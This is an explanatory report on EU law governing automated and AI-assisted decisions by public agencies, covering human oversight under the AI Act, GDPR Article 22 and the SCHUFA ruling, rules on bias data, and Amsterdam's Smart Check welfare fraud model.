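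Standards bodies are trying to specify what the rule requires. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German institute's edition of a draft European standard on oversight, has sections on technical blocks on unreviewed matches, reviewers' independence and reviewers' competence. A companion draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception has to rest on law, so a police chief who is short of staff cannot waive the rule on her own. One argument for the exception is that a lone officer looking for an abducted child at night may not have a second reviewer. But a wrong match by the police may lead to an arrest, which is worse than being thrown out of a shop, so the exception removes the second check where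 a mistake can do the most harm.

The other paragraphs of Article 14 still apply to these systems. When law enforcement authorities use a system to search recorded footage, Article 26 also bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output. An officer would need something besides the match, such as a witness or a phone record. This safeguard explicitly covers only law enforcement authorities, so it does not obviously help an asylum seeker whose face an immigration office has matched to the wrong file.

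Benefit recipients get no second reviewer at all, even when a flag could cost a family its income.

### Is it better to decide every case or to supervise the system?

Article 14 does not require a person to decide each case. Many people equate oversight with a signature, but Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, she is a necessary step in the process, which they compare to a gate. If the decision goes ahead anyway, she is a supervisor who can stop or change it, which they compare to a switch. For example, a caseworker is a necessary step if payments stop only after she signs. If the suspension letter goes out automatically unless someone objects, the people watching the queue are only supervisors, however many there are.

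Under the 2019 Guidelines, a human is "in the loop" if she can intervene in every decision cycle. That would include a caseworker who has until midnight to object to a letter before it is sent. Baum and Laux would call her a supervisor, because the letter goes out if she does nothing.

The timing of a supervisor's intervention also matters. Someone who checks letters before they go out can stop a mistaken one from reaching a family. An auditor who reads last week's letters can improve the system's later decisions, but is too late to stop those letters unless the agency holds them until the audit is over. People can also set limits in advance, such as never letting the software suspend a disabled person's payment, and revise them as they see how the software behaves.

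Baum and Laux treat the oversight in Article 14 as supervision. They define an overseer as someone with systematic preparation who is in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They conclude that good supervision may protect people better than a signature on every case, which Article 22 of the GDPR, on solely automated decisions, seems at first sight to require. A caseworker who clicks "approve" 90 times a day isn't overseeing the decisions, even though each one needs her approval. She is also part of the process she would have to criticise. A supervisor outside the process can spot a pattern of unfair flags across many files and stop the software.

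The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets supervision at its best against case review at its worst. Supervision can fail too. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", in which the job left to the human often becomes harder because the person has less practice and less to keep them engaged. Their own argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it cannot establish which arrangement catches more errors in a real office.

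Even if supervision did catch more errors, some people would have reason to complain. Suppose an agency wrongly suspends 400 payments a year and a good supervisory team reduces this to 200. That is an improvement, but perhaps no official has read the files of the remaining 200 people. One of them might be a woman whose bank balance rose because her late mother's insurance paid out money for the funeral. The database has no field for that, so the software won't detect it and the supervisor's dashboard won't show it. A caseworker who rang her would find out in five minutes.

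Corrêa and colleagues similarly argue that empathy is part of fairness. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that he has a learning disability or looks after his siblings. But discretion can bring in prejudice as well as sympathy, and a caseworker may phone some people and not others.

Still, a lower error rate does not address what happened to the woman with the funeral money. The right to good administration obliges an authority to hear each person before it takes a measure against them, and she was not heard. Article 14 regulates how providers build systems and gives her no right to have a human consider her case. Laux and Ruschemeier add that an agency could comply with the Act's oversight rules and still be making a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

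An agency can have both kinds of involvement. A caseworker could decide before any payment stops, while a separate team, with no targets for closing files, looks for patterns across all files. Baum and Laux recommend such layers for offices where the only practical overseer is also the decision-maker. Combining the two costs more than either alone, but much less than reading every score.

### How much oversight is enough?

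The Act does not specify how many of a system's mistakes overseers must catch for their oversight to count as "effective". An auditor can check a system's documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against fixed thresholds. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) singles out effective oversight as a requirement that is hard to test this way. Whether oversight is effective depends on the overseers and their workplace as well as on the software.

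People may disagree about what counts as a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider states that its system is fair as long as every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then invites four of ten men and three of ten women to an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but it would have passed if it had invited one more woman. The deployer's overseer may reasonably see no unfairness in such small numbers. A court would apply EU non-discrimination law, which does not depend on the provider's threshold. If the overseer lets the result stand, it is hard to say whether she deferred to the machine or used her own judgement.

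The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities in the table. A provider might use it to argue that a modest tool needs no stop button, or that fully explaining each score would be too expensive. The cost argument looks weaker, because paragraph 3 ties the measures to risk, autonomy and context of use and does not mention cost. The Act also leaves open how continuous oversight must be. A benefits agency might monitor its system all day or check it once a week. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for having no provisions on the duration of oversight.

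Official guidance has not yet closed these gaps. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems count as high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that they treat human oversight as a condition of complying with the Act. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission intends to add guidelines on the duties that apply to high-risk systems. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have issued any on Article 14.

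The technical standard is further along but unfinished. DIN published the draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The draft has sections on how quickly people must react, on overloaded overseers, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It also treats testing for automation bias separately from awareness of it. This partly meets Laux and Ruschemeier's proposal that the standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including biases that the Act does not name. A separate international draft, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

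Standards are voluntary, but if a provider follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard on oversight is still a draft and confers no such presumption. It is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's British edition, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. It has a section on measures for deployers to carry out, but the presumption would cover the provider's duties under Article 14, not the agency's duties under Article 26. Market surveillance authorities and courts will have to decide whether five minutes a file is enough.

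## When does data protection law restrict decisions made by machine alone?

Giving a caseworker five minutes per file can also be a problem under the GDPR, which already applies, so the agency cannot wait until December 2027 to address it. If she only has time to approve what the software recommends, the agency may be taking a solely automated decision, meaning a decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR has restricted such decisions since May 2018, whether or not the software counts as AI, so a spreadsheet formula that cuts off payments can break the rule. France already had a similar rule in 1978, and the EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a version of it to all member states.

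### What counts as a solely automated decision?

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the company involved, the Court of Justice listed three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them "similarly significantly". If any of these is missing, Article 22 does not apply, though the rest of the GDPR does.

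The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly. They relied on recital 71, under which a decision may include a "measure". The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Legal effects are easy to recognise in public administration. Someone who is refused housing benefit loses money the law would otherwise entitle her to. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the denial of child or housing benefit as an example.

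It is harder to say when an effect is "similarly significant". A check by the French family benefits agency does not by itself change anyone's entitlement. A letter asking for last month's payslip probably doesn't meet the threshold, but an investigation that freezes a family's income for two months almost certainly does. Much of the argument over fraud scores therefore depends on what happens to people after the software selects them.

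### Which exceptions can a public authority use?

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, and when the person has explicitly consented.

A benefits agency can rarely use the exceptions for contracts and consent. Claimants are entitled to benefits by statute, not under a contract. Consent must be freely given, and under recital 43 of the GDPR this is unlikely when a public authority is much more powerful than the person it asks. A mother who would lose her allowance by refusing has little real choice. The remaining exception is authorisation by law. Recital 71 includes monitoring for fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which lawmakers may give it, so the drafters clearly had public authorities in mind.

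The authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Article 22 does not list these measures for decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU used recital 71 to fill the gap. The law must require the authority to:

- use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures;
- correct inaccuracies and keep the risk of error to a minimum;
- secure the data and prevent discriminatory effects;
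- let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and challenge the decision.

The rights in the last item matter most here, because Article 22(3) expressly guarantees them only for decisions based on contract or consent. Without the Court's reading, a government could have argued that a benefits statute may omit them.

A law that authorises fully automated decisions cannot set aside the rest of the GDPR. An agency relying on it must still follow the data protection principles in Article 5 and have a lawful ground under Article 6. Public bodies usually rely on a legal obligation or a public task, and both grounds need a basis in law. The agency therefore needs legal authority both to process the data and to let a machine decide. One statute can provide both, but a general power to "prevent fraud" does not obviously authorise software to stop anyone's payments.

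Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for special-category data, such as health data. A solely automated decision may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows its use for reasons of substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards. A fraud score that rises because someone receives disability benefits arguably uses health data. Under Recital 71, solely automated decisions should also not concern children. The recital is not binding, but it poses a problem for an agency that scores families.

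Even when an exception applies, the authority must tell people that it decides automatically and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this duty in its 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet.

### How do the rules for the police differ?

Solely automated decisions by the police come under Article 11 of the police data directive.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Police data directive, Article 11 |
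|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule | A "right not to be subject" to the decision | Member states must prohibit the decision |
| Effects that trigger it | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones | Adverse legal effects, or significant ones |
| Exceptions | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent | Authorisation by law only |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a chance to contest | Human intervention |
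| Special-category data | Only with explicit consent or for substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Only with suitable safeguards |
| Profiling that discriminates on the basis of such data | No separate ban | Banned |

The directive is stricter mainly because its rule is worded as a prohibition and the police cannot rely on consent, which a suspect being questioned could hardly refuse. Its ban on discriminatory profiling also has no exceptions.

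In other respects it is weaker. The article requires only human intervention as a minimum safeguard, although the directive's recitals also mention the chance to give one's view, get an explanation and challenge the decision. Its condition for special-category data looks looser than the GDPR's, but a separate article of the directive lets the police process such data only where strictly necessary.

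### What did the Court decide in SCHUFA?

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. It scores a person by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and passes the score to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms. It would not tell her which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

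She complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In 2021 that court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that SCHUFA made an automated decision when it produced a consumer's credit score, even though SCHUFA itself never lent or refused anyone money. According to the Wiesbaden court's findings, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low, so the score had a "determining role".

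The judges were worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have been taking automated decisions. She could have asked the bank, but the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could also have avoided Article 22 by splitting the work, with one calculating the score and another issuing the refusal.

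The judgment did not make credit scoring illegal. The Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden, where the judges had to decide whether an exemption in German law covered the practice, according to a summary by the law firm Michalsons. The Wiesbaden court had already expressed serious doubts. The German provision regulated the "use" of a score, for example by requiring a scientifically recognised method and barring scores based on addresses alone, but not its calculation.

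### What if one public body scores and another decides?

Suppose a tax office gives every household a risk score and sends the scores to a housing benefit office, which rejects nearly every application with a score above 80. On the Court's reasoning, the tax office is making automated decisions about people, even if they never applied to it. It needs a law that authorises the scoring, with the safeguards described above, and it has to explain the logic to anyone who asks. A statute that only lets the benefit office use the scores may not be enough, as the German provision shows.

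The Court's formal answer concerned a credit agency and private contracts, but the reasons behind it apply at least as well to public bodies such as the tax office. Two offices can divide up a decision as easily as a company and a bank can, and a claimant is just as likely to find that neither can explain it.

The tax office would have a better argument if the benefit office often departed from the scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for commentary on constitutional law, points out that the Court used the German judges' description of how heavily banks relied on the scores. The Court did not say how often the recipient has to follow a score for the score to count as the decision. Following it in "almost all cases" is enough, but a court would have very little guidance if the benefit office ignored the score in one case out of five.

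The ruling's effect is also less certain for an agency that, like the French one, both calculates scores and acts on them. The agency making the decision already has the information, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise in the same way. A claimant could still argue that the score determines the outcome, and also that the agency's final decision is solely automated. Whether it is depends on what the agency's caseworkers do in practice.

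### How much does the human have to do?

Suppose the agency stops payments to the woman on sickness benefit whose fraud score is 82. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how the office handles her case, as the following three versions illustrate.

In one version of the case, the software stops payments whenever a score exceeds 80, and no one looks at the woman's file. The agency has taken a solely automated decision with legal effects, which is unlawful unless a statute authorises it and provides the required safeguards. The decision is still solely automated even though an official chose the threshold, because the official set a general policy and never considered this woman's case. A later appeal to a human does not remove the need for a statute, because the chance to appeal is one of the safeguards that the statute must provide.

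The same is true if staff can object to each letter until midnight but nobody opens this one, because a supervisor who could intervene but does not takes no part in the decision.

In another version, a caseworker has to approve each suspension. She approves 90 a day and has never refused one. Formally, a human decides, but under the 2018 guidelines a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, and SCHUFA contains no test for token review, but the judgment gives a claimant a second argument. The Court found it enough that a low score nearly always led to a refusal, without asking whether a loan officer had read OQ's application. If the same reasoning applies within an agency, a claimant could rely on the agency's own statistics instead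 of having to prove what a caseworker was thinking.

The agency might answer that its caseworkers agree with the software because the software is usually right. Statistics alone cannot rule this out. The agency would be more convincing if it could show that caseworkers open the medical evidence, are allowed to disagree with the software without a manager's permission, and sometimes do.

In the last version, the caseworker opens the file, reads the doctor's letter and calls the woman. The caseworker knows what the score measures and is free to ignore it. She still stops the payments, because she finds that the woman has gone back to work. Article 22 does not apply, since the score was only one piece of evidence.

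This last office treats the woman best, but it may owe her less of an explanation of the score than the office with no human would, because the specific right to information about the system's logic applies to automated decisions. She keeps her other GDPR rights, including the right to see her data and correct mistakes, as well as the right to reasons under the principle of good administration.

A harder case falls between the last two, where a conscientious caseworker reads every file but still follows the score 98 times out of 100. Her involvement looks meaningful under the guidelines, but the score looks decisive under SCHUFA. The Court has not had to choose between these readings, so an agency that wants to be safe would get a law that authorises its scoring.

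### Is Article 22 a prohibition or a right to object?

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this is a right to object or a prohibition. A right to object would let an agency automate its decisions until someone complains, while a prohibition would require the agency to qualify for an exception before it starts.

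The wording and position of Article 22 of the GDPR support reading it as a right to object rather than a ban. It is in the chapter on individual rights, directly after the general right to object to data processing. EU lawmakers adopted the police data directive on the same day as the GDPR and used the word "prohibited" there, which suggests they would have used it in Article 22 too if they had intended a ban.

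The structure of Article 22 suggests that it bans the decisions it covers unless an exception applies, even if nobody objects. Explicit consent would be a strange exception if an agency could go ahead whenever people stayed silent. People covered by the contract or consent exceptions can already ask for a human to intervene. If Article 22(1) gave everyone else only that same right, the exceptions would hardly differ from the rule.

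The 2018 guidelines had treated the article as a prohibition, and the CJEU agreed in SCHUFA. It called the rule "a prohibition in principle" that applies without anyone having to invoke it. The Court gave this point a single paragraph, which is brief for such an old dispute, but the wording leaves little room for doubt. The law firm Bristows reads it the same way in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

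The difference matters most to people who do not know that a machine has made a decision about them and so cannot object. Under a prohibition, the agency has to justify its system in advance, and a data protection authority can act even if nobody complains. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a fine of €825 million against Uber to Article 22. Public bodies may face less financial risk than companies, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether its authorities can be fined.

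### What would the data omnibus change?

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the data omnibus. Its version, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), made two main changes. It replaced the "right not to be subject" with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations that are now exceptions. It also widened the exception for contracts, so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have taken it.

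The Commission presented both changes as clarifications that would give companies more legal certainty. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

EDRi's objection to the first change is plausible but not conclusive. The phrase "only where" still rules out everything outside the three situations, and it might even have settled the old dispute in favour of a prohibition. But judges usually read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might read the conditions of a permission more broadly. People would also lose the clearest statement that the right belongs to them.

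The change for contracts would make more practical difference. A lender now has to show that automation is necessary, and under the 2018 guidelines it can't if a less intrusive method would work as well. A customer can therefore argue that the lender's staff could have read her application. The proposal would remove that argument. If several automated methods were equally effective, the lender would still have to choose the least intrusive one, but it would not have to consider having a person decide.

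These changes would make little difference to a benefits agency, because the Commission left the exception for decisions authorised by law unchanged. The proposal also did not redefine "decision", so the SCHUFA ruling on scores would probably still apply. Police forces could be affected later, because a recital provides for adapting the police data directive once the GDPR changes become law. The recital does not specify what would happen to the directive's Article 11.

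The member states, which negotiate in the Council, at first seemed to reject the rewrite. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomes the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 from the February 2026 compromise. But the changes returned in a different form in the compromise of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Its redrafted Article 22 restores the "right not to be subject" but appears to keep the wider exception for contracts, and the recital still states that a company may automate a decision that a human could take. So the May draft met EDRi's objection to the wording, but apparently not the concern about contracts.

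The Council had planned to agree on its position in June. It took the item off the agenda after eight member states led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a statement by the Czech association AAVIT, which welcomed the delay.

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council document ST 14756/26). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the GDPR's definition of personal data and added rules on AI training, cookies and security incident reporting. White's summary does not mention Article 22, so companies that hope to rely on the May draft's wider exception for contracts cannot tell from it whether that wording survived.

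The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its industry and civil liberties committees, which share responsibility for the proposal, published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the text largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. But a draft report does not bind the Parliament, and in early October *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the Parliament's political camps as still far apart.

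Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), citing the news site netzpolitik.org, expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It can begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that. Until a new law takes effect, the current Article 22 applies, as does the Court's ruling that it is a prohibition.

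## How do the data rules protect privacy and equality, and where do the two conflict?

An agency can avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker properly decide every case, but it must still justify the records it used to build its model and those it runs through the model each month. The data rules in the GDPR and the AI Act protect people's privacy, and they also protect equality, because skewed records produce skewed scores. These aims can conflict. To find out whether a model treats people of foreign origin worse, someone has to know which people are of foreign origin, and the GDPR generally prohibits using data on ethnic origin.

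### Can an agency train a model on tax and housing records?

A city office that pays housing benefit might want to build a model to detect fraud, using ten years of tax returns and the city's housing register. Together, these records cover 300,000 households, most of which have never claimed the benefit.

The office needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Companies that scrape the web to train AI often rely on their "legitimate interests", according to a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities (*Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, 2026). Public authorities cannot use that ground for their official tasks, so the office needs a statute. A power to verify a claimant's income lets a caseworker look up one tax return, but it is much less clear that it lets the office copy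 everyone's returns to train a model.

Purpose limitation is probably the biggest obstacle. The tax authority collected the returns to assess tax, and the office may reuse them only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, the people concerned consent, or a necessary and proportionate law allows it. Compatibility depends on the link between the purposes, the context in which people gave the data, how sensitive it is, the possible consequences, and the safeguards. People are required to file tax returns, and reusing them here could lead to a fraud investigation. The housing register is a little closer to the new purpose, since housing benefit depends on where people live.

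The office would have a weak argument if it described training as statistics, which the GDPR treats as a compatible purpose with safeguards. Recital 162 excludes results that support decisions about particular people, and a fraud score supports such decisions.

Data minimisation means that the office may use only the data it needs. The EDPB suggests that developers define precise criteria before collecting anything, filter out categories they don't need, consider synthetic data, and anonymise or pseudonymise what remains. Its guidelines cover only private companies, but the principle binds public bodies too. The office should ask whether 20,000 households would do as well as 300,000, and whether it needs the medical deductions on a tax return, which can show that someone is ill. Under the GDPR, data scientists need a reason for each field, though they often prefer to start with every available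 field and see which ones help.

The data must also be accurate. For scraped data, the EDPB recommends reliable sources, timestamps and validation before training. Without a timestamp, the housing register might still list a man at a flat he left in March, and the model could then treat his former partner as hiding a second income. Correcting the register later does not by itself change a model already trained on the old entry.

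Accurate records can still add up to a skewed dataset, for instance if inspectors have mostly checked single mothers.

### What does Article 10 of the AI Act add?

The EU AI Act's *Article 10* deals with this kind of skew. From 2 December 2027, providers of high-risk systems for uses such as public benefits must manage their training, validation and testing data in a documented way. They have to account for:

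- their design choices;
- how they collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection;
- how they prepared it, for instance by labelling and cleaning it;
- what they assume the data measures;
- whether they have enough suitable data;
- possible biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and what they do about them;
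- gaps in the data, and how they can fill them.

The item on assumptions is easy to overlook. If a column headed "fraud" records every overpayment, the model will learn to predict overpayments, which the office will call fraud.

The article singles out bias in systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. If a model sends inspectors to one district, they will find errors there, and the next version of the model will learn from those errors.

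The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for their purpose. They must suit the place where the deployer will use the system and the groups it will be used on. A model trained on applicants in Hamburg may therefore need new data before an office in rural Bavaria uses it. If a system does not involve training a model, these rules apply only to the test data.

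Article 10 governs data quality and gives no general permission to process data. Recital 63 of the AI Act states that the Act is not a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides one. The housing office could truthfully document that its data came from tax returns and still have no right to use them. A provider that finds too few foreign-born people in its dataset must address the gap, but it needs a separate legal basis to collect more records about them. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), which compares the Act with the GDPR, attributes such tensions to the laws' different approaches, since the AI Act regulates product safety and the GDPR protects a fundamental right directly.

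### Why does finding bias require sensitive data?

Consider a hypothetical agency with 10,000 claimants, of whom 2,000 are foreign-born. Five per cent of each group commit fraud.

| | Native-born | Foreign-born | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Claimants who commit fraud | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest claimants | 7,600 | 1,900 | 9,500 |
| Honest claimants the system flags | 304 | 190 | 494 |
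| Share of honest claimants flagged | 4% | 10% | 5.2% |

The agency could correctly report that its system wrongly flags 5.2% of honest claimants without revealing that an honest foreign-born claimant is two and a half times as likely as an honest native-born one to face an investigation. Foreign-born people are 20% of the claimants but 38% of those wrongly flagged. Fraud rates can't explain the gap, because they are the same in both groups.

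The agency can fill in the first two columns only if it knows where its claimants were born. Country of birth is not on the GDPR's list of special-category data, but it can reveal ethnic origin, which is on the list, and the Court of Justice interprets the list broadly. Sex and age are not on the list, so the agency can check for bias against women or older people under the ordinary rules.

Deleting the column on origin from the training data would not solve the problem, because a model can infer origin from other fields, such as the number of past addresses. The agency could guess people's origin from their surnames, but that would create new sensitive data of poorer quality. It could ask for volunteers, but people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes this as a clash between non-discrimination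 law and data protection law.

Some agencies have not audited their models for bias. The French family benefits agency confirmed to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never done so, according to the newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

### When may an agency use sensitive data to look for bias?

The AI Act originally addressed the conflict in Article 10(5), which would have let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It did not cover deployers, so an agency that bought its software could not have relied on it. Six days before Article 10(5) was due to take effect, the AI Omnibus replaced it with a broader Article 4a.

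Article 4a of the EU AI Act keeps this permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. EU lawmakers explain in the recitals that deployers can also cause bias. In the housing office, for example, caseworkers might dismiss flags on native-born claimants and pursue the rest. Article 4a already applies, so providers can look for bias before the duties in Article 10 begin.

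Anyone who uses the permission must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits prevent re-use, and state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can open the data, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
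5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

In the hypothetical agency, a small team could link country of birth to a set of pseudonymised past cases, produce the table above, correct the model and delete the link. Caseworkers would never see where a claimant was born, and nobody could use the information to choose whom to investigate.

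The fourth condition could hinder independent audits, because an outside auditor may count as another party. The agency could run the auditor's tests itself and hand over only the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust the agency's figures.

Article 4a expressly creates no obligation for deployers, or for providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. A benefits agency may check whether its staff introduce bias when they use a fair model, but the article does not require this. The agency is still bound by non-discrimination law, although a claimant who suspects discrimination will find it hard to prove without the figures from such a check.

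The first draft of Article 4a was looser. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who supervises the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle. They accepted that undetected bias may put more people at risk than checking for it does. But they noted that EU law generally prohibits using special-category data and said exceptions should be narrow. Lawmakers adopted most of their suggestions.

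| What the EDPB and EDPS asked for | What the adopted law contains |
|---|---|
| Use only where "strictly necessary"; the proposal had weakened this to "necessary" | "Strictly necessary" in every case |
| Outside high-risk systems, use only where the possible harm is serious enough | Bias likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination; no separate test of seriousness |
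| Examples of systems outside the high-risk category that would justify it | One example, tools that score applicants for public permits or licences |
| Clarity on whether "may" implied a duty to look for bias | No duty under the extended permission |
| Supervision first and foremost by data protection authorities | No supervisor named in Article 4a; the GDPR's conditions and supervision continue to apply |

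The main request that lawmakers met only in part was for a test of seriousness. Almost any bias in a public benefits system could harm fundamental rights, so the adopted wording may not exclude much. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, insisted that data protection authorities keep a central role in supervision, in a statement published by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation*, 2026).

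The data omnibus, still under negotiation, would add another exemption. According to the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, it would cover "residual" special-category data in the development and operation of AI, meaning sensitive data that remains in a dataset although the developer tried to keep it out. Article 4a, by contrast, covers data that an organisation deliberately uses to look for bias.

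### What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair model?

Amsterdam began designing a fraud-detection model called Smart Check in 2019. That year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the state wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, was becoming public. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

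The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. A score above 0.56 meant the application should go to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow and left out nationality, gender, age and postcodes.

As further safeguards, the city carried out a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment. According to its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checked each flag, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. Staff had training and written instructions against relying too much on the model.

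The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, did not. Its objections led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Correcting for bias could not have resolved this objection, which is close to the proportionality test in Article 52(1) of the Charter.

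The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then tested the model on recent applications, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model's 15 inputs did not include nationality or gender. It was still 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

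The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few agencies do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

Whether a model counts as biased depends partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
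| Share of those who needed no investigation that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged people whom it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last because flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

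No adjustment could have equalised all four while the model still made mistakes. Judging by the figures, staff considered about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others worth investigating, and when those rates differ, closing one gap generally opens another. The agency in the earlier example does not have this problem, because both its groups commit fraud at the same rate. Amsterdam admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement, so its rates were also partly a matter of opinion. The AI Act refers to bias but does not specify which measure to use.

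To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities whose cases had deserved investigation and to people with non-Western nationalities whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap had widened for parents, a group the city had not checked.

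Then the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. (The city's register entry dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.) The bias reversed: the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people for investigation than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them.

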